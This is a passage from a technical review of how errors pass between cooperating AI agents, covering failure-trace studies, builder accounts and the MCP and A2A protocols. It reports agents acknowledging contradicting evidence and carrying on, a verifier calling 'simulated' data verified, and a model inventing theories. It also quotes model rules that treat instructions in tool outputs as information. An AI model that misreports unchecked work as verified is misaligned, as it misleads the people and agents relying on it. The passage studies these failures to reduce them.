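| An observation misread or dropped | 10 |
| A fault in coordination between agents | 8 |
| A fault in a tool or its interface | 7 |
| A defective task description | 4 |
| A fault in an external system | 1 |

In the Who&When runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through. The instruction to look for the earliest fault favors early steps, but the human labels provide some check. Claude chose the same step as the human experts in 40 of 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, the wrong assumption was usually already in a plan or a list of facts, and the step the experts had labelled decisive acted on it. In most of the 11 later cases, the agents had repaired the mistake the experts had labelled, and a different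 one caused the failure. The loophole in the definition of a decisive mistake allows such labels.

Commonly, one agent formed a wrong belief about the task and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. The median path had five recorded links. Invented facts typically reached the final output within five steps, while misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps.

Most errors started in an agent's own plans or beliefs, and the handoff only passed them on. The main exception was ten CaptainAgent runs in which the manager gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents never received the real question.

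### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the final failure. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. These last two groups, 60 runs in total, make up the reported 88% of cases in which the evidence existed and no agent acted on it.

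Claims about what an agent had in its input are partly inferences. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), Who&When contains only what each agent produced, while a newer corpus, TraceElephant, also records the context each agent saw at each step. An annotator who knows that a run failed can also spot a contradiction more easily than an agent in the middle of the run.

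An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The agent that made the error or its orchestrator did so in 17, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in only three. In a further 14 runs, an agent expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", but nobody followed up. The agents responded in some way in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected that the work was looping and changed the next action, but kept the assumption that had caused the loop.

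The method almost guarantees the finding that no response removed the error, because each record follows an error whose consequences reached the final failure. An error that an agent had removed in time would not be the one on record. The finding still shows how repairs fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents repair errors successfully.

### Which safeguards would have reached the error

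For every run, the annotator also judged which safeguards could have observed the error and reached the place where it was stored.

| Safeguard | Would have reached the error | Most direct safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 runs (74%) | 11 runs |
| Task terms and limits fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 (43%) | 17 |
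| Rules for stalled runs and for stopping | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Source records for stored facts | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |

Recording the source of each claim was most often the direct remedy, because a rule against storing claims without a source would have prevented many invented facts. Better rules for messages between agents would have addressed fewer than one error in five, which fits the finding that most errors were already in an agent's beliefs before it sent them.

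Restoring an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

These are judgments rather than test results, because nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. They also leave out false alarms. An independent judge might have caught 70 of these errors but also rejected a lot of good work in other runs. Under the earlier break-even condition for gates, such rejections can cancel the benefit.

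Wang and colleagues checked by hand the 11 cases in which Claude chose a later step than the human experts. They say the next step is for people to check more of Claude's records, and they would not be surprised if this changed some of the labels for how an error began. They annotated fewer than half of the 203 available traces and chose them by batch, not at random. The runs come from research frameworks that answered questions or wrote programs in closed test environments, and in 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system. The CaptainAgent teams used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the percentages may not apply to systems built on current models.

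### An answer that no agent gave

In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the software around the agents then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. None of the 126 CaptainAgent runs ended this way. Wang and colleagues noticed the pattern while reading the Magentic-One runs and confirmed it with a text search of all 184 Who&When runs, so this finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgment.

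Human annotators blamed the orchestrator for four of those 25 failures and another agent, mostly the web surfer, for the other 21. They may have identified real mistakes made before the crash, but the agents might have recovered from them if the run had continued. Zhang and colleagues report that all three of their methods correctly identified the web surfer as the agent responsible for most failures in this system, but a content filter had cut short some of the runs behind that result.

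Other collections of failed runs may also include failures that the agents' behavior did not cause. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs of tool-using agents and removed 12 for this reason.

A downstream agent that received such an answer would have no sign that the run had crashed, which would be an extreme case of confidence laundering. The harness could prevent this by returning an error instead.

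### Why failure logs can't give rates

A collection of failed runs leaves out the runs in which agents corrected an error and succeeded, so it can't show on its own how often agents correct errors. Suppose an upstream agent makes an error in 200 runs. The downstream agent repairs 150 of these errors, or 75%, and the other 50 runs fail. Researchers who collect only the failures see 50 inherited errors and no successful repairs. If the downstream agent had repaired only 20 errors, they would see 180 inherited errors and still no successful repairs.

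The 88% figure has the same limitation, so it isn't the chance that an agent ignores a contradiction. Most runs in which an agent noticed the contradicting evidence and corrected the error would have succeeded, and so would not be in the corpus.

Failed runs alone can also point to the wrong cause. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both failed and successful runs. These are its results for Gemini 3 Flash:

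| Failure mode | In failed runs | In successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 71% | 59% |
| Incorrect verification | 66% | 14% |

Step repetition is almost as common in successful runs as in failed ones, so looking only at failed runs would make it seem a bigger problem than incorrect verification, which distinguishes the two groups much better. Calculating the risk of failure from these percentages also requires the overall failure rate. A run with incorrect verification has an 83% chance of failing if half of all runs fail, but a 34% chance if only a tenth do. Hard tasks may also cause both the incorrect verification and the failure, so correcting the verification might help less than these figures suggest.

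Measuring how often errors spread or get corrected requires every run, including the successful ones, and a way to tell whether each intermediate result was right. Barrak's experiment had both. Researchers can also measure these rates by planting errors, as long as they keep every run. Who&When Pro contains planted errors but leaves out the runs that succeeded despite them, so it can't show how often agents recover.

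## What builders and practitioner surveys report

Most of the failed runs in the previous section came from research frameworks run on test questions. Evidence about agents that serve customers and employees comes mainly from surveys and from accounts by the companies that build them.

### How often the reader is another agent

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and collected 306 responses between July and October 2025. Their main results cover the 86 respondents who said their system was in production or in a pilot. Of these, 67 answered a question about their system's main direct users. The published percentages correspond to 35 systems that mainly serve employees, 27 that mainly serve customers or the public, and five (7.5%) that mainly serve other agents or ordinary software.

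Five systems are too few for a precise estimate. Even with a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 16%. Pan and colleagues recruited at agent conferences and through LinkedIn, Discord and X rather than at random, and they acknowledge that their sample leans toward successful deployments. The figure is also a year old.

The 7.5% is based only on who the final user is, so it doesn't measure how common handoffs are. The law firm's three agents would count as a system that serves people, since the letter goes to a client. Pan and colleagues' interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents give a better idea of what happens inside such systems. Four teams had a planning agent that sent work to specialized agents, and a fifth had some agents that produced work and others that verified it. So at least a quarter of these teams had agents that read other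 agents' output. Other teams used fixed pipelines, some with more than 20 subtasks.

About 68% of the systems in the survey ran at most ten steps before they needed input from a user, and 74% of respondents relied on people to evaluate the output. But a person who checks only the final output can have the same problem as the reviewer in Singh and Pawar's pipeline, who saw a consistent report but no sources.

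Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents between February and May 2026 and then surveyed 80 more. They found that requirements documents increasingly serve both the human team and the agents that take them as input, and that some teams now write them more explicitly for that reason. Teams also test and version their prompts and specifications, as they do with code. These findings don't update the 7.5% figure, because they concern documents that agents read before they start work, not the output of deployed systems.

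Both groups of researchers also found that builders worry about changes in the model itself. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keep an older model running beside a newer one because the rest of their system depends on the older one's behavior. Lyu and colleagues describe cases where a provider updates a model and the agent plans and uses tools differently, even though the team has changed nothing. At a handoff, such an update could change how the downstream agent reads a message with the same format and wording as before.

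### Anthropic's research system

Builders' own accounts have details that surveys lack. A team that ran a system can show that a failure happened and describe what it changed in response. It usually can't show how often such failures happen elsewhere, since it chooses which ones to write about. It also can't easily prove what caused an improvement if it changed several things at once. The companies that publish these accounts also sell products that their advice may favor.

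Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature of Claude that searches for information and writes a report. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, because the window cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, which search in parallel in separate context windows and return condensed findings. When the lead agent has enough information, a separate citation agent reads the documents and the report to find the passages that the report should cite.

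In the first versions, the lead agent caused problems by writing short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task.

When subagents return results to a lead agent, Anthropic recommends that they store some of their work in files and send only a reference, an idea similar to the shared objects in CaveAgent. This is meant to avoid a "game of telephone", in which each retelling loses something, and it saves the tokens needed to copy long outputs. Anthropic says the method works especially well for structured outputs such as code, reports and charts, but gives no measurements of how much information it preserves. The lead agent also has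 to open the file, because a short note sent with the reference can leave out as much as any other summary.

The citation step comes after the lead agent has combined the findings, so it mainly helps the report's reader. It also can't make up for a poor source, since a citation to one can still be accurate. Human testers noticed that early agents tended to choose content farms (websites written to rank high in search results) over more authoritative sources such as academic PDFs. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts, which it says helped.

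Anthropic reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. This doesn't show that dividing the work is better in itself, because multi-agent systems also use more tokens. According to Anthropic, agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses almost four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says that such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. Tran and Kiela's argument for single agents, by contrast, assumes equal budgets.

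Anthropic sells access to its models by the token, so it earns more when customers build systems that use more tokens. But in the post, it also warns about the cost and advises against multi-agent systems when agents must share the same context or depend heavily on each other. It considers most coding tasks a poor fit.

### Cognition's case for one continuous context

One day before Anthropic's post, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. In it, co-founder Walden Yan (2025) imagines several agents building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The subagent assigned the background misunderstands its task and builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another subagent builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a third agent has to combine the two.

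Yan's first principle is to share the full trace with each agent, not just individual messages. He argues that giving every subagent the original request wouldn't be enough. In a real system, the request comes from a long conversation, and the lead agent may have used several tools before it decided how to split the work. Any detail of that history can affect what a subtask means.

Even with the full trace, two agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices. The bird and the background may both fit the request and still have different visual styles. Yan's second principle is therefore that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions give bad results. The contract agent makes such a decision when it writes 16 March into its record. Yan's default is a single agent that does all the steps in order and keeps one continuous history.

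Yan supports most of this argument with an invented example, but also describes a failure that Cognition saw in its own product. In 2024, many large models were bad at producing correctly formatted code edits, so Devin and other tools had a large model explain the change in text and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often made the wrong edit when the explanation was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, builders more often had one model decide on the edit and make it in a single action, which removed the handoff. Yan doesn't give the small model's error rate.

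The two companies disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic's subagents search and read, while Yan is mostly concerned with agents that write code, and he accepts subagents that only answer a well-defined question. They differ more over compression. Anthropic sees condensing a large amount of material for the lead agent as the purpose of a subagent, while Yan sees the loss of context between agents as the main danger. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a record of a session with Yan, compares splitting a task to playing telephone, a comparison Anthropic also uses.

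A single agent also has to compress its history, however, when a long job no longer fits in the context window. Yan suggests using another model to reduce the history to key details, events and decisions, and he warns that this is hard to get right. The agent then continues from a summary, much as a downstream agent would, and could lose the second contract date in the same way.

### What Cognition changed by 2026

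Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition had put some multi-agent systems into use. He still thinks agents that write in parallel are rarely practical. In the designs that work, one agent makes the changes and others give advice.

Cognition has a separate agent, Devin Review, check code written by Devin. Devin Review finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and Cognition classes about 58% of them as severe. The two agents go back and forth, fixing most of the bugs before a person looks at the code.

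Yan says this works best when the reviewer does not see the coding agent's history, an exception to his earlier principle of sharing full traces. He gives two reasons. The reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question an assumption the coding agent took from the user's instructions. It also has a shorter context, and models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows. The reviewer still has the evidence it needs, because it can read the changed code and explore the rest of the program.

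Yan argues that a model reviewing its own work in a separate agent isn't biased toward it the way a person would be. The figure of two bugs per change shows that the reviewer finds some bugs, but not how many it misses or how many of its warnings are false. Yan also says that repeated reviews often find new bugs, which either the earlier reviews missed or the fixes introduced. To test his claim about bias, Cognition would have to compare reviews of the same code by the model that wrote it and by different models.

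A reviewer without the history can also object to things the user asked for, so the coding agent filters the reported bugs using what it knows about the user's instructions. Yan says models can do this reasonably well with dedicated prompting. However, the agent that wrote the code is then deciding which criticisms to accept, and it could act on false alarms or reject valid warnings. Yan gives no figures for either error.

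In another design, which Cognition calls "smart friend", a cheap, fast model does the work and can consult a stronger one. Cognition found problems with the handoff in each direction.

| Problem | What Cognition did or suggests |
|---|---|
| The weaker model doesn't know when it needs help | Require at least one consultation, or one for certain jobs such as merging conflicting code |
| It passes on only part of what it knows | Give the stronger model a copy of the full context |
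| It asks too narrow a question | Have it ask broadly what to do, and let the stronger model comment on anything important |
| The stronger model guesses about a file that the weaker one never opened | Have it tell the weaker model to read the file and ask again |

In the last row, a downstream agent recognizes that its input is incomplete. By default, the stronger model often made up a theory instead. Lin and colleagues' AgentAsk used a separate model to ask for missing information, while Cognition tries to get the receiving model to ask.

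The first version of smart friend didn't work well because Cognition's own model, SWE-1.5, was too weak to know when to ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help or what to ask. Yan says the successor, SWE-1.6, is better but still not good enough. This admission is more credible than most claims in company posts, since Cognition develops and promotes those models. He also reports "real gains" from pairing Claude with OpenAI's GPT models on the hardest problems, but gives no numbers.

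Devin can also manage other Devins on larger tasks. The manager agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well and wrongly assumed that the other agents had the same information they did. Agents also didn't pass on discoveries that affected the others' work unless Cognition worked specifically on getting them to. In 2025, Yan had expected communication between agents to improve automatically as models got better at communicating with people. He now attributes the missing messages to training, which hasn't put models in settings where they needed to send them.

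Anthropic has moved in a similar direction on at least one point. Yan says it has launched a beta experiment that lets its smaller models consult its larger ones. But the two companies aren't independent sources, because Cognition builds on Claude models and Anthropic quotes Yan praising them on a customer page. Both companies also sell coding agents.

### One weak search and a lopsided synthesis

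Agents that only read and report can still mislead the next agent. An engineer at Sentry, a company that sells software monitoring, found this while building a research system. Sentry's *Debugging multi-agent AI* describes three agents that examine a disputed technical question, such as whether to rewrite a program in another language. An Advocate argues for the change and a Skeptic argues against it. A Synthesizer then reads both briefs, but not the search results behind them, and writes a balanced analysis.

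The analyses kept leaning toward one side. The engineer read the tool results in the trace and found that the Advocate's searches each produced three or four solid pieces of evidence, while the Skeptic's search terms matched the available material poorly and returned a single generic result. The Skeptic's brief was therefore thin, and the Synthesizer gave more weight to the Advocate's better-sourced one. None of the agents reported an error, and running times and token counts would not have revealed the problem.

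The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully match the engineer's complaint. The engineer says the system argued against changes that deserved support, whereas a weak Skeptic should have tilted it in favor of them. Perhaps the direction of the tilt varied by topic. A direct test would be to give both agents equally good search results and see whether the analyses became balanced.

If the explanation is right, the Synthesizer responded reasonably to what it received. A thin brief can mean that there is little evidence against a proposal or that the search was poor, and the Synthesizer couldn't tell which. Source records for the claims in the briefs would not have helped much, because the Skeptic never found the missing evidence. A useful handoff would also have included the search terms and the number of relevant results, so the Synthesizer could discount the imbalance or ask for another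 search.

Sentry, which sells a tracing product, presents the case as an argument for tracing multi-agent systems. The trace helped the engineer find the weak search, but only after the analyses had come out lopsided. The engineer also warns against unnecessary agents. An earlier project passed startup ideas from a market analyst to a technical advisor and then to a critic, but one agent with all the tools gave the same output faster and at a lower cost.

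## What agent protocols and model rules say a message must carry

Anthropic, Cognition and Sentry each designed their own handoffs, which works as long as one company controls both agents. Agents from different companies need a shared message format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides one for agents calling tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) provides one for agents delegating work to other agents. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), a guide for builders, dates the final version 1.0 to March 2026. In August, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation.

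Both specifications use "must" for a requirement, "should" for a strong recommendation and "may" for an option. They are good evidence of what a message can contain, but no evidence of what deployed agents write in the optional fields or whether receiving agents act on those fields.

### What an MCP result can carry

In MCP, a server offers tools, and a client calls them for the model and gives the model the results. A developer can put an agent behind a tool, so an MCP result can be a handoff between agents.

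Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's July 2026 version, allows two kinds of tool output. The "content" field holds text, images, audio, links to files or the files themselves. The "structuredContent" field holds JSON, such as the contract agent's date. If the tool's developer publishes an output schema for the JSON, the server must follow it and the client should check that it did.

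A developer could therefore write a schema that rejects any contract date without a source and a confidence level. But output schemas are optional, and MCP defines no standard field for either item. In the specification's example, a weather tool has to return a temperature, a humidity and a description of conditions, but doesn't have to return the weather station or the time of the measurement.

Tools that return JSON should also return the same JSON as text, for compatibility with older clients. One example in the specification puts a short sentence in the text field instead. If the contract agent's developer did the same and listed the second date only in the JSON, an agent whose client passes on only the text would not receive that date.

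Some other fields come close to what a doubtful handoff needs.

- A link to a file could point to the scanned contract. By the data-processing argument, this may be the most valuable item in the message, because the downstream agent can then look for itself. The link doesn't show which page supports which claim.
- An annotation can give the time a file was last modified, which would help an agent notice last year's filing. Another gives a priority, such as 0.9, which indicates how important the content is. An agent could easily misread that number as a confidence.
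- An error flag marks a failed call. In the specification's example, a tool rejects a departure date in the past and gives the current date so that the model can try again. The crashed Magentic-One runs should have returned a flag like this. It doesn't help with the contract, because the first agent's call succeeded.
- A server can answer a call with a request for more input. The contract agent could return a form asking which date counts, and the client would repeat the call with the answer. This only works if the agent recognizes that it has a question.

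According to the Model Context Protocol's blog, tools can also have annotations that describe their behavior, including whether they only read data or can destroy it. The annotations don't record how often a tool is right, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

The July version also removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is now independent of the others (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to connect several calls returns an identifier, and the model includes it in later calls. A harness could use the same method to keep source records attached to their claims.

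### What an A2A result can carry

One goal of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is to let agents work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. Yan's early principle of sharing the full trace is therefore not the default, and the upstream agent has to send any evidence the downstream agent needs.

The client agent sends a message, and the remote agent usually creates a task, which has a status and produces one or more artifacts. With the data types listed in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, an agent can record doubts or sources only in optional fields.

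| Object | What it must contain | Where doubt or sources could go |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | An identifier and at least one part | Description, metadata, extensions |
| Part of an artifact or message | Text, a file, a link or structured data | The content itself, metadata |
| Message | An identifier, the sender's role and its content | Metadata, extensions, references to earlier tasks |
| Task | An identifier and a status | Metadata, a message attached to the status |

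Under the specification, agents should return results in artifacts, and clients must not rely on messages for critical information. A client that loses its connection can miss status messages, and the remote agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history. If the contract agent puts the date in an artifact and "cover page differs" in a status message, the client may receive the date without the warning.

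A task has one of nine states, including working, completed, failed, rejected and input required. "Completed" means the task finished successfully, and there is no state for a finished but doubtful result. The contract agent would report "completed" in all twenty runs. If it detected the conflict, it could switch the task to "input required" and ask which date counts.

Once a task is complete, the remote agent rejects further messages about it. A downstream agent with a question has to start a new task that refers to the old one. The remote agent should use that reference to understand the question, but nothing guarantees that it still has the scan or remembers why it chose 16 March.

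Another state, "authorization required", is relevant to the case of the vendor summary that nobody had approved for sharing. One agent's prose made the missing approval sound like a formality, but a state has a fixed value that can't be softened in this way. Ghumare stresses that entering the state doesn't give permission for anything, and that permission obtained for one interruption doesn't cover later messages. But of the four parts of a binding condition that Sun and colleagues list, the state covers only the order to stop and, roughly, the unmet prerequisite. The person who can approve and the permissible fallback still have to be written as free text.

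### Adding fields through extensions

Agents can agree on additional fields through extensions. An agent lists its extensions on its card, the public file that describes what it does and how to reach it. If the card marks an extension as required, a client that doesn't support it gets an error. An extension can prescribe a schema for messages, according to A2A Protocol's earlier documentation, so a group of law firms could require every extracted date to come with its source and any conflicting date. The specification gives the address of a "citations" extension as an example, but doesn't define what the extension would contain.

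Two existing extensions meet part of this need. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes a traceability extension that attaches a log of the steps an agent took. Such a log could show that the agent opened the contract, but not whether the contract supports the date.

The other comes from protolabs and attaches the model's own confidence score to a finished task. The documentation gives an example with a score of 0.85 and the explanation that two sources agreed. If the model gives no score, the software leaves the field out. The score covers the whole task rather than single fields, an example of what Xia and colleagues call structural flattening. Like any stated confidence, it may also rank answers poorly.

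A2A's core protocol has a field for digital signatures on the agent card, but not on artifacts. A valid signature shows that the card has not changed since the key holder signed it. Ghumare notes that the client must still decide whether to trust the organization behind the key. Even if artifacts were signed, a signature on the contract date would only prove which agent had chosen that date.

### Pramana's four kinds of claim

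In *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) argues that MCP and A2A lack a typed way to state what a claim rests on. He is right that neither core specification has a standard field that distinguishes a measurement from a quotation or a guess, so two companies that add such a field will probably do it differently. But he describes the protocols too narrowly when he offers as evidence that an MCP tool result is a "content blob" and an A2A message is a text payload. Both protocols accept structured data and links to files, and an MCP output schema can require particular fields.

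Pramana, his proposed extension to both protocols, adds the missing vocabulary. It gives every important claim one of four types, an author, a time and the details someone would need to check it. The name and the types come from classical Indian theories of knowledge.

| Type | What the claim rests on | How a program checks it | Does the check need a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A direct observation or a structured record | Fetches the record and compares the field | No |
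| Citation | A source | Fetches the source and checks the quotation | No |
| Inference | Earlier claims | Repeats the reasoning | Not if a theorem prover or similar program can do it |
| Analogy | Similarity to a known case | Recalculates the similarity | Not if the similarity measure is fixed |

If a language model does the check, it may give a different verdict on another run, even with settings meant to remove randomness. For such checks, Pramana records the model's inputs and output so that an auditor can repeat the check and compare the results.

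In the contract example, the date would be a citation claim with a link to the scan and the words on the signature page. The program would fetch the scan, confirm that the file hadn't changed, find the quoted date and return "verified". The deadline of 15 April would be an inference claim, which the program would verify by repeating the addition. Both verdicts would be correct about what the program checked, but the letter could still be wrong. A citation of 3 March from the cover page would also pass.

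Kadaboina acknowledges this limit, describing Pramana as a way to verify the record of a decision and leaving the quality of the decision to others. But a downstream agent that sees only the word "verified" may assume that the decision itself is sound. This risk is greater with the analogy type. If an analogy claim doesn't include a similarity score, the program returns "verified" whenever it can calculate a similarity, however low. Kadaboina recommends that regulated users reject such verdicts.

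Pramana's way of attaching its record also won't work with every MCP result. It adds the record to structuredContent under its own key, and Kadaboina expects tools that don't know the key to ignore it. But in the July 2026 version of MCP, structuredContent can be a list or a single number, which can't take an extra key. A strict output schema could also reject the key.

An exhaustive check of 38,563 possible states of Pramana's software found no violation of its rules, such as the rule that a claim reaches a final verdict only once. No experiment has tested whether agents make fewer errors when they receive Pramana's records.

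Kadaboina also piloted the alternative, a panel of language models that review code. The panel's false-positive rate differed by about 40 percentage points between collections of problems. He suspects that the quality of the reference solutions contributed, but can't rule out that the prompts suited one collection better. Either way, a reviewer's false-positive rate depends on the tasks, as repair and harm rates do.

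### Stored, signed and supported

A doubtful claim can also gain standing through memory, when one agent stores a guess and another finds it weeks later among established facts. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) separates six questions about a stored claim that are easy to confuse. Suppose the law firm saves the contract date in a shared memory and the first agent signs the entry.

| Question | For the entry "contract date: 16 March 2026" |
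|---|---|
| Is it in the official memory? | Yes |
| Did the named author write it? | Yes, the signature is valid |
| Does the evidence meet the firm's rules? | No, if the rules require that no other page disagrees |
| What is the agent's stance? | An interpretation, because it chose between two dates |
| May this reader see it? | Yes, if the reader is the client |
| Is it true? | Unknown |

A "yes" to any of the first five questions doesn't answer the last one, whether the claim is true. A signature proves who wrote a claim and that nobody has changed it, but the claim can still be wrong. A claim without support may still be true. He and Yu leave truth outside their system, which controls only what an agent is allowed to assert.

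Their system gives each stored item a role. Some roles are for observations and reports from a known person, some are for conclusions drawn from earlier items, and some are for unverified material, including guesses and information from the model's training. An item that depends on unverified material can never become an observation or a report. This blocks one route to confidence laundering, because rewriting a guess in a firm tone doesn't change its role.

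The rule doesn't forbid an agent from labeling a deadline a "deterministic derivation" when the date behind it was a guess. This matters in a chain of agents because the label sounds reassuring, though it is accurate only about the arithmetic. Derived items keep links to everything they depend on, so the record still shows that the date was a guess, but the reader or the software has to follow those links to find out.

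He and Yu also define when two items count as independent confirmation. Let *R*ᵤ and *R*ᵥ be the original sources behind items *u* and *v*. The items are independent only if

*R*ᵤ ≠ ∅, *R*ᵥ ≠ ∅ and *R*ᵤ ∩ *R*ᵥ = ∅.

Each item must have at least one accepted source, and the items must not share any source. The contract record, the deadline calculation and the client letter all give 16 March, but they count as one source because all three come from the same scan. If an agent reports that "two consistent sources agreed", those sources would have to pass this test before the agent's confidence meant much.

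In a test of 24 cases, the system let none of 19 unsafe statements through without qualification and kept all five legitimate ones. A simpler rule based only on source tags let 18 of the 19 through. He and Yu wrote the cases themselves, and the test involved no language model, so it confirms only that the program follows their rules. The system also covers only statements about the agent, its user and people or organizations connected with them. This largely excludes facts such as a contract date, which would need the same distinctions.

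### Recording the whole history

A handoff record describes one claim, so to investigate a wrong letter, the firm would also want the history of the whole run. PROV, a 2013 standard from the web standards body W3C, provides a general vocabulary for such histories. It represents entities, activities, agents and the relations between them, according to a survey of agent traces by Wang and colleagues that builds on the standard. Here, the scan and the JSON record are entities, the extraction is an activity that used the scan and produced the record, and the contract agent is the agent responsible for it. PROV-AGENT, a 2025 extension, adds types for what happens inside AI systems, such as prompts, model calls and tool use.

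PROV can record that the date was derived from the scan, but that record doesn't show whether the scan supports the date. In the survey's scheme, a path from a source to a claim is only a "candidate" link until somebody records whether the source supports or contradicts the claim. Wang and colleagues use the term "attributable hallucination" for a claim that is derived from a source but not supported by it. One example is the Point72 answer in NumTrace, which gives a real figure for the wrong entity.

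Building such a history is harder when a job involves more than one company. Ghumare notes that a request can go through A2A to an agent that calls several MCP servers, with separate logging at each layer. A2A's task and context identifiers help join the A2A logs, but someone still has to collect the other logs from companies that may not want to share them.

### Rules for models

Protocols define the message, and the model's developer influences how the model treats it. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give tool outputs no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar rule for results that subagents return to Claude. Under the constitution, when an agent relays an approval it has no authority to grant, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody gave approval.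 In the vendor-summary case, such a report would be a reason to check with the person responsible.

These rules mainly concern who may give orders. A false contract date isn't an order, so a model can follow the rules perfectly and still rely on it. The constitution goes a little further on reliability, since it lets Claude trust a well-established programming tool more than a low-quality website. A tidy record from an unfamiliar agent falls somewhere between the two. Under the constitution, Claude should also write clear instructions to other agents and make approvals easy to verify.

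In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software risks, listed cascading failures and insecure communication between agents as separate risks for agentic applications. The distinction also makes sense for unintentional errors, because an agent can send a wrong date over a perfectly secure channel.

### An illustrative handoff record

The record below is an example for the invented contract case. No study has tested this combination of fields. The last column gives the closest evidence for each field.

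| Field | Value | What experiments have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The contract date is 16 March 2026 | Cao and Dou found that claims kept their meaning better inside a structured record, though much of the effect may come from the format |
| Status | Unresolved, because two pages give different dates | Bronder tested an "unchecked" label, and any effect was small enough to be chance |
| Source | Signature page, date line, with a link to the scan | Zhu and colleagues tested whether cited figures match their sources, but not whether passing the source on helps the next agent |
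| Confidence | 0.55 that 16 March is the contract date, from 20 runs | Shi and colleagues found that probabilities helped on some benchmarks, using receivers trained to read them |
| Rival value | 3 March 2026, cover page, 0.45 | LProp passed on lists of possible answers, again to trained receivers |
| Not checked | Emails or other documents that could show which date the parties meant | Not tested |
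| Instruction to the reader | Don't rely on one date alone; work out the result for both, or ask a lawyer | Not tested as a field |

The contract agent shouldn't fill in all of this itself. The harness tracks which file the agent opened, so it can add the link and keep the record attached to the date. It can also count the answers from repeated runs. The instruction has to come from the designer, who knows what the date is for. The model still has to fill in the claim, the status, the rival date and the unchecked items, and it can get any of them wrong, as the agents in NumTrace did with their fields.

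The confidence field takes the most computation to produce and is perhaps the least useful one here. It requires 20 runs, and even then a 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that return 16 March extends from about 34% to 74%. That share may also differ from the chance that the date is legally correct. The rival date changes the outcome, and including it takes almost no extra computation once the agent has read both pages.

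In MCP, the record could go into structuredContent, with an output schema that requires the status and the conflicting date. In A2A, it belongs in the artifact, in the same part as the date, so the warning arrives with the date. A client that displays only the text would also need the warning in the text.

With this record, the deadline agent can pass on 2 April as the deadline, which is safe under either contract date. It should write a new record for the deadline instead of copying the 0.55. The letter can then include that deadline without the doubt, while the firm keeps both dates in its records in case the client asks about withdrawing later.
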